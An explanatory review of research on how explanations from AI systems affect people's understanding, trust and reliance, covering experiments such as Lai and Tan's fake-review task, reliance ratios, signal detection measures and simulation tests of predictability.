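# How machine explanations affect people's understanding, trust and decisions

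## What is being tested when people are shown a machine's explanation?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the part of computer science that tries to let people see why or how a machine reached its output, such as a diagnosis, a credit decision or a piece of text. The explanation is the information a person receives with the output about where it came from. Early rule-based programs, known as expert systems, could already answer "why" questions, but XAI became a research field of its own after 2016, when DARPA, the research agency of the US military, began to fund ways of explaining systems too complex to read directly. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) write in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that the programme made users' trust its central objective. Finding out whether explanations change what people know, feel or do requires experiments on people.

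In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2018) paid online workers to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Half of the reviews were genuine ones from TripAdvisor, and the other half were fakes that crowd workers had been asked to write. A simple classifier, which adds up a learned weight for each word, labelled 87% of unseen reviews correctly. In one version of the task, participants saw each review with the classifier's label ("genuine" or "deceptive") and with ten words shaded in blue, darker where a word carried more weight. The label is the machine's advice and the shading is its explanation, and participants could ignore both.

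The classifier is simple by current standards, but it makes the different outcomes easy to tell apart. A participant understands the classifier if she can predict how it would label the next review, trusts it if she expects it to do the job well, and relies on it if she goes along with its label. Her own accuracy is a separate outcome. The shading did not show whether a word counted towards "genuine" or "deceptive", so she could easily feel well informed and still be unable to predict the next label.

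### Kinds of explanation

The shaded words are an example of feature attribution, which gives each part of the input a score for how much it contributed to the output. For a classifier that only adds up word weights, the scores come straight from the weights. Scores are harder to read off more complex models, so methods such as LIME fit a simple model that imitates the complex one around a single case, and present the simple model's weights. For an image, the scores are shown as a heatmap over the picture. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners. About 71% had used feature attribution, and between them they named 16 different techniques for it.

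Explanation by example shows people other cases for comparison. Lai and Tan showed another group of participants two similar reviews from the classifier's training data, one genuine and one deceptive.

A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for the output to change. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of an applicant who was refused a loan with an income of £30,000 and would have received it with £45,000. In general, such an explanation lists some variables with their actual values, then gives other values that would have changed the result if everything else had stayed the same. Ideally the change is small, but the smallest change is not always the most useful, because some facts about a person cannot be altered. The explanation describes how the system's output depends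 on facts outside the system, not how the system works inside. Wachter and colleagues intended it for people subject to a decision, who may want to contest it or get a better result next time. Helping someone use a machine's advice to make a decision is a different purpose, and success at one does not imply success at the other.

Expert systems give their explanations as rules. Wachter and colleagues repeat an example from the older literature, in which a program is asked why a tax cut is appropriate. Its answer is that the preconditions for a tax cut are high inflation and trade deficits, and that current conditions include both. A plan serves a similar purpose for a machine that acts in the world. A robot, for example, can display the steps it has completed and the ones that remain.

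Written reasons are explanations in ordinary sentences. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) computed the three features that counted most in a decision tree's prediction and had a language model turn them into prose, which participants read beside the advice. A language model can also write reasons for its own answer, but there is no guarantee that they match the computation that produced it. Researchers use "faithfulness" to mean the extent to which an explanation reports what actually produced the output. Other kinds of explanation can also fall short of this. Afroogh and colleagues point out that a simple model that stands in for a complex one has to differ from it somewhere, or the complex model would not have needed explaining.

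All these examples are local explanations, which concern one particular output. A global explanation describes how the system works in general, such as which variables matter most across all cases. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, found some form of local explanation in almost every study, which makes sense when the user's job is to accept or reject a specific recommendation.

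### Understanding, trust and reliance

People can show that they understand a machine by saying or predicting what it will do and why, but not by giving a high score to a questionnaire item such as "I understood how the system works". Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, tested explanations in a chess-teaching assistant and concluded that most explanations raise users' satisfaction whatever their quality or correctness. Satisfaction is less likely to raise scores on a simulation test. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, describe two versions of this test. In forward simulation, the person receives an input and an explanation and has to state the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, the person also receives the output and has to say what change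 to the input would produce a different one.

Trust is an attitude, and the usual account of it comes from research on autopilots and industrial controls. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines it as the attitude that an agent, which may be a machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is behaviour, such as engaging an autopilot or accepting a machine's label. Lee and See write that trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance". In their account, beliefs about the machine shape trust, trust shapes an intention to rely on it, and the person acts on that intention if circumstances permit. An operator can trust a controller and still leave it off because there is no time to engage it, or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Workload and confidence in one's own skill also affect whether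 people rely on a machine.

Researchers do not use the words "trust" and "reliance" consistently. Lai and Tan call the share of labels that participants followed "trust", but Lee and See would call it reliance. Anyone comparing studies has to check what the researchers measured.

People can trust automation too much or too little. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the automation can do, while overtrust exceeds the automation's capabilities and distrust falls short of them. As examples of overtrust, Lee and See cite the pilots of an Airbus A320 who failed to take manual control even as the autopilot crashed the aircraft, and the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who did not step in when its automated navigation malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. As an example of distrust, they cite paper mills where operators undermined the benefits of automated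 controllers by rejecting them.

Calibration also includes resolution and specificity. Resolution is good when a large difference in capability produces a correspondingly large difference in trust. Specificity is high when trust applies to particular functions or moments rather than to the whole system. For example, a person might trust the review classifier on long reviews but doubt it on short ones.

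Lai and Tan found something like poor resolution, at least in behaviour. They told some participants that the classifier was right about 87% of the time and told others, falsely, that it was right 70%, 60% or 50% of the time. Participants accepted its predictions only slightly less often as the stated accuracy fell. They even followed a classifier with a stated accuracy of 50%, no better than a coin toss, more often than the same classifier with no stated accuracy. This difference largely disappeared when the researchers explained that 50% meant 5 correct answers out of 10.

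Lee and See treat information about a machine's performance, such as its stated accuracy, as one basis of trust. Another is information about process, or how the machine works, which is what most explanations provide. In principle, explanations could help people calibrate their trust by letting them notice when the machine's method does not suit the case at hand. Explanations could also raise trust merely by being present, and an experiment has to be able to distinguish the two effects.

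### The three-group experiment

The standard experiment randomly assigns people to three groups. One group works without machine help, a second sees only the machine's answer (the AI-only condition), and a third sees the same answer with an explanation. Lai and Tan's study includes these three groups and several others, each with 80 participants who judged 20 reviews apiece.

| What participants saw | Reviews they judged correctly |
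|---|---|
| Review only | 51.1% |
| Review and label (AI-only) | 61.9% |
| Review, label and similar reviews | 69.7% |
| Review, label and heatmap | 72.5% |
| Review, label and a statement of 87% accuracy | 74.6% |

The heatmap group outperformed the unaided group by 21 percentage points, but about half of that gain came from seeing the AI's label alone. The explanation's effect is the difference between the heatmap group and the AI-only group, about 11 points, because only that comparison holds the advice constant.

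*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) uses this comparison to define the behavioural value of an explanation. The value is the average score of people who see the case, the machine's prediction and the explanation, minus the average score of people who see only the case and the prediction. It can be negative. The choice of baseline matters a good deal in practice. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled the two comparisons separately and found only a small additional gain over AI-only support.

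There is a theoretical reason not to expect too much from explanations. Guo and colleagues consider an ideal reasoner who knows exactly how cases, predictions and true answers are related. The method computes the explanation from the case and the prediction, which this reasoner already has, so the explanation adds no information and the reasoner's best achievable score stays the same. Real people are not ideal reasoners, and an explanation can help them find useful information in the case that they would otherwise have missed. But even an excellent explanation adds nothing if they had already found that information or if the case held little of use.

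The comparison with the AI-only group shows the effect of presenting an explanation, but not whether people used its content. Lai and Tan checked this with a fake heatmap, which shaded words at random. Participants who saw it followed 73.4% of the labels, against 78.7% with the real heatmap, both higher than in the AI-only group. When Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data, they put the gain in accuracy at 10 points for the real heatmap and 7 points for the random one, with overlapping margins of error. Unaided participants were hardly better than chance and the classifier was right 87% of the time, so almost anything that made people accept more labels would make them more accurate.

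Decision-makers need appropriate reliance, which means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Accepting wrong advice is overreliance, and rejecting right advice is underreliance. Discrimination is the skill of telling right advice from wrong, and a person can become more willing to accept advice in general without getting any better at it. We can roughly check for this in the heatmap group. If participants followed 78.7% of the labels and judged 72.5% of the reviews correctly, with a classifier that was right 87% of the time, they must have followed about 79% of the right labels and about 74% of the wrong ones. Lai and Tan's statistical test found no reliable difference between these two rates in this group. The heatmap seems to have made people more willing to accept the label without making them much better at spotting a wrong one. No group reached the classifier's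 87% accuracy, so the study found no sign of complementarity, in which a person and a machine together do better than either alone.

### Tests with people and tests without them

The people in the hotel-review task were online workers whose judgments affected nobody. Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations of explanations by how far they are from actual use. In application-grounded tests, the system's intended users work with it on the real task or part of it. For example, doctors make diagnoses, or pupils do homework with hints and then sit an exam. An important baseline is how much human-written explanations help other people do the same task. These tests are slow and expensive, but they give the strongest evidence.

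Human-grounded tests have people do a simplified version of the task. Examples include Lai and Tan's experiment, simulation tests, and trials in which people pick the better of two explanations. Lay participants are cheaper and easier to recruit than specialists, and an abstract task suits general questions, such as which explanations people can understand under severe time pressure.

Functionally grounded tests involve no people. The researcher chooses a measurable proxy for the quality of an explanation, such as how few features a model uses, and shows that a new method scores well on it. Doshi-Velez and Kim considered this most appropriate once experiments with people had already validated the type of model in question. They also accepted it for methods that are not yet mature and for cases where testing on people would be unethical. A good score is weak evidence that an explanation is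 useful unless someone has shown that the proxy tracks usefulness, for example that shorter explanations help people more.

Tests without people nevertheless dominate the literature, according to *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026). For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025), Suh, Hurley and colleagues searched titles and abstracts in Scopus, a large database of scholarly publications, for terms such as "explainable AI" and "interpretable machine learning". After excluding reviews and work not in English, they had 18,254 papers. Only 253 of these also had a phrase such as "human experiment", "user evaluation" or "end-user feedback" in the title or abstract. Three people scored each of the 253, set aside 16 as off topic, and found some form of human evaluation in 128, or 0.7% of the 18,254.

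That figure is probably too low. The list of phrases left out "user study" and "participants", two very common terms in this kind of research, and every paper outside the 253 was counted as having no human test, although nobody read those papers to check. Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold error would only bring the share to 7%. Other counts are higher. Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model classify 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024, and 11% of them included user studies. The researchers checked 25 of the model's answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them. Suh and colleagues also cite a review by Nauta and others, in which one in five of 300 papers reported an evaluation with users. The share also varies by venue. Venues for research on human-computer interaction publish more user studies, and neither of the conference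 counts was designed to cover them. In all of these counts, papers that test on people are a minority.

Some of the existing tests are weak. Of the 128 papers, 13 did not report how many people took part, and some relied on two or three experts. According to Suh and colleagues, many evaluations consisted only of asking people whether they found the method explainable, or having them compare it with an obviously worse alternative.

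## How can researchers tell whether trust and reliance are well placed?

Trust is an attitude, so researchers usually measure it by asking people. Automation researchers have long used a questionnaire by Jian, Bisantz and Drury (2000), in which people rate twelve statements about a system on a seven-point scale. Some express trust ("The system is dependable") and others suspicion ("The system is deceptive"). Hoffman and colleagues (2023) put together questionnaires for explainable AI, with one scale for trust in the system and another for satisfaction with its explanations. Many experimenters use shorter questionnaires. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, used four items, including "I think I can trust the AI" and "In my opinion, the AI is trustworthy".

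Such a scale measures how much trust people report, not how much the machine deserves, so a higher score isn't necessarily a good result. Suppose the average rises from 4 to 5.5 out of 7 when explanations are added. That is an improvement if people had trusted the machine too little, but a problem if they already trusted it too much. To study calibration, researchers have to vary the machine's reliability and see whether the ratings change with it. Even then, they can only tell whether trust moved in the right direction, since nobody knows what percentage of correct answers would justify a 5 out of 7.

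Ratings are also a weak substitute for observing behaviour. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared participants' scores on a scale of trust and willingness to believe an AI system with how often they followed its advice. The correlation was 0.425, so the scores accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. Participants who made more use of the evidence behind the advice tended to give the system lower scores, so a low score can come from someone who is checking carefully.

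### What experiments measure

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on decisions made with AI advice. Nearly all included some kind of rating, but the experiments also used a variety of behavioural measures.

| Measure | Studies using it (of 22) |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of the final decision | 16 |
| Overreliance (accepting wrong advice) | 13 |
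| Switching to right advice after a wrong first answer | 10 |
| Keeping a right first answer against wrong advice | 9 |
| Underreliance (rejecting right advice) | 8 |
| How often people agree with the advice | 8 |
| How often people change their answer after advice | 8 |

Raees and Papangelis left out studies that recorded only accuracy, agreement or switching, so these counts do not show how common good measurement is in the field. No measure appears in every study they did include, which makes the results hard to compare.

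Simple rates of overreliance and underreliance don't separate the influence of advice from mere agreement. Suppose a participant thinks a hotel review is fake and then sees a machine wrongly label it fake. If she answers "fake", she is usually counted as overreliant, although the machine did not change her mind. Similarly, someone who already knows the right answer is credited with "appropriate reliance" whenever the machine agrees. To measure the influence of advice, researchers need to know what the person would have answered alone. In 20 of the 22 experiments, participants gave a first answer, saw the advice and then gave a final answer.

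### Two ratios

Schemmer and colleagues use the person's first answer to define two ratios, both of which exclude cases where the person and the machine agreed from the start.

- *Relative AI reliance* covers the cases in which the first answer was wrong and the advice was right. It is the share of these in which the person switches to the right answer.
- *Relative self-reliance* covers the cases in which the first answer was right and the advice was wrong. It is the share of these in which the person keeps the right answer.

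Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance both run from 0 to 1, and a perfect judge of advice would score 1 on each. The two ratios need to be read together, because a person who always switches to the machine's answer scores 1 on relative AI reliance and 0 on relative self-reliance, while a person who never switches scores 0 and 1. When there are only two possible answers, someone who switches at random in 30% of disagreements will score about 0.3 and 0.7. The ratios therefore add up to about 1 for anyone who cannot tell right advice from wrong, and to more than 1 for anyone who can.

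Schemmer and colleagues tried out the ratios with 200 online participants, who judged 16 hotel reviews as genuine or fake. Half of the participants saw only the classifier's label, and the other half also saw words highlighted in colours that showed which label each word counted towards. The classifier was 86% accurate overall, but the researchers chose the reviews so that it was right on half of them.

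| | Label only | Label and highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Relative self-reliance | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Average trust rating (out of 7) | 4.45 | 4.40 |

The questionnaire showed no effect of explanations, but the behavioural data show that people with explanations switched to correct advice more often, a result of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.05). Schemmer and colleagues argue that explanations did not just make people more willing to accept advice, because relative self-reliance did not fall significantly. That is plausible, but with about 100 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest fall.

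They also take the 71.9% in the label-only group as a sign that participants could recognise wrong advice. The ratios do not support this. Participants in that group switched in 29.6% of disagreements when the machine was right and in 28.1% when it was wrong, almost as if they were switching at random. They kept their right answers because they seldom changed any answer. With explanations, the two switching rates were 38.9% and 30.5%, so participants did distinguish right advice from wrong, but only a little.

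Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024) studied 274 participants in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*. Neither highlighted features, nor examples, nor the two combined improved any form of reliance compared with advice without an explanation. Participants accepted wrong advice more often when explanations contained examples, even though these explanations seemed to make the model easier to interpret.

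Studies that ask people for an answer before showing them the machine's recommendation don't match many workplaces, where people see the case and the recommendation together (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025, *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*). People may also cling to an answer once they have given it, so the ratios partly measure willingness to change one's mind. That willingness may matter less where people haven't committed to an answer.

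### Discrimination and readiness to accept

Researchers can use signal detection theory, which comes from the study of perception, to separate a person's ability to judge advice from their general tendency to accept it. In this model, each piece of advice seems more or less convincing to the person, who accepts whatever passes a certain threshold. Right advice is more convincing on average, but there is a lot of overlap, and some wrong advice looks very good. Discrimination, written d′, is the difference between how convincing right and wrong advice seem on average, measured in units of their spread. The position of the threshold, written c, reflects how readily the person accepts advice.

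Both numbers come from two rates: H, the share of right advice that the person accepts, and F, the share of wrong advice that the person accepts. The formulas are

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.75) is about 0.67 and z(0.90) is about 1.28. A d′ of 0 means that the person cannot tell right advice from wrong. A negative c means that the person leans towards accepting, and a positive c means that the person leans towards rejecting.

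Here is an invented example in which people choose between two answers, so that rejecting wrong advice always gives the right one.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted (H) | 75% | 90% |
| Wrong advice accepted (F) | 50% | 73% |
| Discrimination (d′) | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Threshold (c) | −0.34 | −0.95 |
| Accuracy if the machine is right 80% of the time | 70% | 77.4% |
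| Accuracy if the machine is right 50% of the time | 62.5% | 58.5% |

The 70% is the sum of right advice accepted (0.8 × 0.75 = 0.60) and wrong advice rejected (0.2 × 0.50 = 0.10). The explanations make people accept far more advice, both right and wrong, and leave d′ unchanged. This raises accuracy by more than 7 points with the better machine, but the same change in behaviour lowers it by 4 points with the worse one. Accuracy rises only if the machine is right more than about 61% of the time. An experimenter who tested only the better machine and reported only accuracy could conclude that the explanations had helped, although participants had not become better at judging advice. Participants would have been more accurate still, at 80%, if they had accepted all of the better machine's advice.

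In this example, the gap between the two acceptance rates shrinks from 25 points to 17, but d′ does not change. The theory assumes bell-shaped impressions with equal spread, so for a given d′ the gap has to narrow as both rates approach 100%. If that assumption is wrong for a particular task, d′ can mislead too, so it helps to report H and F alongside it.

Schoeffer and colleagues prove that if a person cannot distinguish right advice from wrong, and the machine is right more than half the time, the person's expected accuracy rises linearly with the share of advice they accept. With a machine that is 70% accurate, a person who accepts half of the advice at random will be right 50% of the time, and one who accepts 90% will be right 66% of the time.

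They also describe two imaginary explanations that both raise accuracy from 50% to 60% with this machine. With the first, people accept only 30% of the advice, and everything they accept is right. With the second, people accept 90% and reject only advice that is right. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, likewise warn that researchers cannot tell from the combined accuracy of a person and machine which kind of change produced a gain.

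Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, applied signal detection to ten existing datasets, covering over 41,000 decisions on tasks from skin cancer diagnosis to spotting faked videos. When people's first answer differed from the machine's, they adopted correct advice in 34% of cases and resisted wrong advice in 80%. By the formulas above, these rates give a d′ of roughly 0.4 and a c of roughly +0.6. People could judge the advice to some extent but were very reluctant to change their minds, even though the machines were right 77% of the time overall.

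Distinguishing readiness to accept advice from discrimination helps researchers decide what to fix. In Lai and Tan's hotel-review task, where unaided people were close to guessing, accepting more advice would have helped a great deal. In a task on the sentiment of book reviews, people were right 88% of the time and the machine 84%. Their readiness to accept advice was already about right, and only better discrimination could have helped much. Berger and colleagues also looked at 16 conditions with explanations and found no clear overall gain in discrimination. However, those conditions varied, and in some, participants saw an explanation without the machine's answer.

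A recommendation or an explanation can change how much evidence people need to reach a decision without measurably changing their accuracy. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people judged whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words. One group had no help, a second received a recommendation that was right 70% of the time, a third received the recommendation with an explanation, and a fourth could explore the evidence but received no recommendation. Accuracy and d′, a measure of how well people distinguish presence from absence, did not differ reliably between the groups. But people who received recommendations needed less evidence to say a theme was present. Their decision threshold, c, was lower than the unaided group's by 0.19 with the recommendation alone and by 0.34 with an explanation added. People who only explored the evidence had a threshold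 close to the unaided group's.

Benk and Miller counted a correctly spotted theme as a hit, not a correctly accepted piece of advice, so their d′ measures skill at the puzzle and cannot be compared directly with Berger and colleagues' figures. The shift to a lower threshold, which they call a "hidden bias", is not always harmful. Unaided participants were very reluctant to report a theme, with a c of about 1.16, so lowering their threshold somewhat might do no harm. The effect depends on how often themes are present and which kind of mistake does more harm. In a criminal investigation, for example, a lower threshold would mean more false accusations.

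### Comparison with an ideal decision-maker

Discrimination and threshold describe what people did, but not how well they could have done with the information they had. The usual definition of appropriate reliance also depends on hindsight. If a machine is right 95% of the time on a certain kind of case, it is sensible to accept its advice on those cases, even when the advice turns out to be wrong.

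Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, therefore compare people with an ideal decision-maker, who sees the human's own answer as well as the case and the machine's answer, and follows whichever answer is more likely to be right in such a case. The comparison uses four scores:

- The *baseline* is the score from always following the human or always following the machine, whichever is better.
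- The *benchmark* is the ideal decision-maker's score.
- The *constrained benchmark* is the ideal decision-maker's score when forced to accept the machine's answer as often as real participants do, though still free to choose the best cases for it.
- The *observed score* is what participants achieved.

The difference between the benchmark and the constrained benchmark is the loss from accepting too much or too little advice. The difference between the constrained benchmark and the observed score is the loss from accepting advice in the wrong cases. Suppose the baseline is 70, the benchmark 90, the constrained benchmark 88 and the observed score 74. Working with the machine could have added 20 points but added only 4. Of the 16 points lost, 2 come from accepting the wrong amount of advice and 14 from accepting it in the wrong cases, so telling these people to trust the machine more or less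 would gain them little.

Guo and colleagues found a pattern like this when they reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues (2021), in which people answered multiple-choice questions from a law school admission test with help from a machine about as accurate as they were. Explanations had not significantly improved performance, and Bansal and colleagues suspected overreliance. Participants did accept more advice than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this reduced their performance very little. Nearly all of the loss came from misjudging which questions to accept advice on.

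The reanalysis of Lai and Tan's study found that the machine was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker gained little from also consulting the participants' judgments. The experiment could show whether explanations made people accept good advice, but it left almost no room for complementarity, however good the explanations were.

The benchmark is hard to estimate when every case is a different text. Guo and colleagues mainly used a version in which the ideal decision-maker effectively learns the right answer to each case from the experiment's own data, which sets the benchmark too high. They reached the same conclusions when they grouped similar cases together, which gives a more cautious estimate. Still, the benchmark is an upper limit, and real people might not have been able to earn all the points they missed.

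### Could participants have found the right answer?

Experimenters who conclude that participants relied poorly on a machine assume that the participants had the information to rely on it well. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* that many experiments do not provide this information. Participants need to know their options, the possible outcomes and how the experimenter will score their choices. They also need to know enough about how the machine's predictions relate to the outcomes to work out the best choice, at least in principle.

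Their example is an imaginary study in which people decide whether to book flights with the help of a model that predicts delays. Participants learn that the model is right 80% of the time and that each mistake will cost them 50 cents, but not how often flights are late. The model displays a confidence figure, but its description is too vague to make up for the missing information. People who see explanations follow wrong predictions more often, and the study's researchers conclude that explanations cause overreliance.

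Suppose the model is right about 80% of late flights and 80% of punctual ones. If half of all flights are late, 80% of predicted delays will come true. If only one flight in ten is late, just 31% will, because false alarms about the many punctual flights will outnumber correct warnings. Whether participants should rely on a predicted delay therefore depends on the share of flights that are late, which they were never told.

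Hullman and colleagues checked 46 experiments on AI-assisted decisions published between 2018 and 2021. Their framework applied to 39, all of which drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 7 of the 39 gave participants enough information in every condition, and another 3 did so in some conditions. Of the 39, 25 also scored answers by a different rule from the one used to pay participants.

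One reply is that people outside the laboratory rarely receive such figures either and have to use what they know. Hullman and colleagues answer that if participants must do the same, the experiment also tests whether their background beliefs happen to match the researchers' data. They suggest recording people's own predictions and treating the task as a choice between those predictions and the machine's, as Guo and colleagues do. They use perfect rationality as a standard to give "bad decision" a definite meaning, and don't expect anyone to meet it.

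The objection does not affect comparisons between randomly assigned groups. If people with explanations accept more wrong advice, the explanations caused it. But the experimenter cannot conclude that those people judged badly given what they knew. Schemmer and colleagues, for example, did not tell participants how accurate the classifier was. On the selected reviews it was right half the time, while participants alone were right about 55% of the time. Someone who could not tell right advice from wrong would have done best to ignore it all, yet the ratios count every refusal of right advice as underreliance.

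### Simplified tasks and real decisions

Researchers can use good measures and still reach the wrong conclusion if they choose the wrong task. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested this with photographs of 24 plates of food and a simulated AI that judged whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients. The AI was right 75% of the time. It explained its judgments with either four photographs of plates it classed as similar or a list of the main ingredients it had recognised. Some of its errors were visible in the explanations, such as mistaking churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce.

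In one online experiment, 183 participants did a simulation test. They saw a plate of food, its true fat content and the explanation, and predicted what the AI would decide. In another experiment, participants saw the AI's recommendation and explanation and made the decision about fat content themselves. Everyone who received explanations saw and rated both kinds.

People who predicted the AI's decisions preferred the version with example photographs and trusted it more, while people who made their own decisions preferred and trusted the version with ingredient lists. Yet the people making their own decisions were better at recognising the AI's errors with the example photographs. A designer who relied on their ratings would have chosen the explanation that was worse for catching mistakes.

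Buçinca and colleagues think attention explains the difference. People can't do a simulation test without studying the explanation, but when making a decision they can glance at it or skip it, and people tend to avoid mental effort when they can. An additional in-person study had a related problem, because talking through their reasoning seemed to make participants think harder than they otherwise would. The evidence comes from a single topic and a simulated machine, and the online workers had no personal stake in the fat content of the plates. The "actual" task was therefore still some way from a real decision about what to eat, but the change from predicting to deciding was enough to reverse people's preferences.

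## Do explanations help people predict what a machine will do?

In a simulation test, people predict a machine's output, which may be a label, a price, a written answer or a robot's next action. If explanations improve understanding, people should predict better with them than after seeing the outputs alone. The version that Hase and Bansal (2020) designed for *Evaluating Explainable AI* has four steps:

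1. The person studies 16 cases with the machine's outputs but no explanations.
2. She predicts the machine's output on new cases.
3. She studies the same 16 cases again, this time with explanations.
4. She predicts the output on the new cases a second time.

In a forward simulation test, a person sees a case and predicts the machine's output. In a counterfactual test, the person sees a case, the machine's output and an altered version of the case, and predicts the output for the altered version. The person then predicts again after seeing an explanation of the original output.

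The gain from explanations is the difference between the two scores. Three points matter less to someone who started at 50% than to someone who started at 95%, so Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, divide the gain by the largest gain that was possible:

gain = A(with) − A(without)

normalised gain = [A(with) − A(without)] / [1 − A(without)]

Suppose people predict 60% of a machine's outputs correctly without explanations and 72% with them. The gain is 12 points out of a possible 40, so explanations have closed 30% of the gap to perfect prediction. A rise from 90% to 93% also closes 30% of the gap, but that gap is only 10 points, so a few lucky guesses can change the result a lot.

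In a carelessly designed study, people can score well without learning anything about the machine. Some explanations reveal the machine's output, either directly or through a probability, so people have to be tested on different cases from the ones explained. Hase and Bansal found three earlier studies that had used the same cases for both. People can also score well by ignoring the machine and giving the true answer. Hase and Bansal's classifiers were right more than 80% of the time, so people who did this on ordinary cases would have scored over 80%. To prevent this, they chose test cases so that the classifier was right on half of them.

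In their study, everyone answers the same questions twice, and no control group does both rounds without explanations, so some of the gain could come from practice.

### Explanations of classifiers

Hase and Bansal obtained 39 usable tests from a pool of 32 students, all of whom had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One classifier judged whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative. The other judged from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Each student saw one kind of explanation per test:

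- LIME gave weights to the features that mattered most.
- Anchor gave a rule, such as the presence of a certain word, under which the output would almost always stay the same.
- The prototype method showed the most similar case from a stored set.
- The decision boundary method changed the input step by step until the output flipped.
- The composite combined all four.

The table shows the change in correct predictions, in percentage points. The first two results columns and the last two split the same data in different ways.

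| | Reviews | Income | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct without explanations | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only two of the 20 changes were statistically significant. LIME closed 38% of the gap to perfect prediction on income records, and prototypes closed 26% in the counterfactual test. With 20 comparisons, chance alone would produce about one significant result. The margins of error were around 8 to 13 points either way, so the study could easily have missed a useful gain of 5 points. Still, the results suggest that none of these methods reliably produced a large improvement, even though practice favoured them.

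Two examples suggest why. The review classifier rated "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive, and LIME attributed this to "funny" and "moment". The altered sentence kept both words but replaced "sucks" with "bothers", and students who had seen the LIME or prototype explanation mostly predicted, correctly, that the output would not change. The classifier also rated a sentence about "a bittersweet film" as positive, and Anchor's rule was that the sentence contained "bittersweet". The altered version replaced that word with "teary". The rule covers only sentences containing "bittersweet", so it did not help predict the output without it. To predict the effect of a change, a person needs to know which features the output depends on, and an accurate explanation may not include that information.

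Students also could not look back at the explained examples during the forward test, and some said they found it hard to remember what they had learned.

### Easier to predict but no easier to correct

Instead of explaining a complicated model, designers can use a simple one and show people how it works. People can follow such a model only if it is small. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, asked 1,000 people to work out the outputs of models that researchers usually consider interpretable. The more operations a model needed, the less accurate people were.

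Someone who can predict a model might also be expected to notice when it goes wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, with four experiments and 3,800 online participants. The task was to estimate the sale prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. The simplest version of the model used only two facts about each apartment:

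price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

In the first experiment, 1,250 people were randomly assigned to five groups. Four groups had a model that priced apartments using either two facts about each one or eight, with its formula either visible or hidden. The fifth group had no model. Everyone saw the same apartments, and on ordinary apartments the two models gave the same prices to the nearest $100,000. For each apartment, participants with a model guessed what price it would give, saw that price, and then gave their own estimate.

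People who saw the two-fact formula predicted the model's prices much better than the other groups, partly because the formula was on the screen while they guessed and they could do the arithmetic. People who saw the eight-fact formula did worst, even worse than people who saw no formula.

Being better able to predict the model's prices did not help people use the model better. On ordinary apartments, people who could see how a two-fact model worked followed the model's prices no more closely than people given an eight-fact model with hidden workings. Both groups would have been more accurate if they had copied the model's prices.

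The last two apartments tested whether people could catch a mistake. One was an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The two-fact formula priced it at about $1.5 million because the formula adds $350,000 per bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. People who saw a formula stayed closer to this inflated price than people who did not. The other was a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms that had sold for $649,000. The two-fact model priced it at $1.19 million, and people with no model estimated its price more accurately than people with one.

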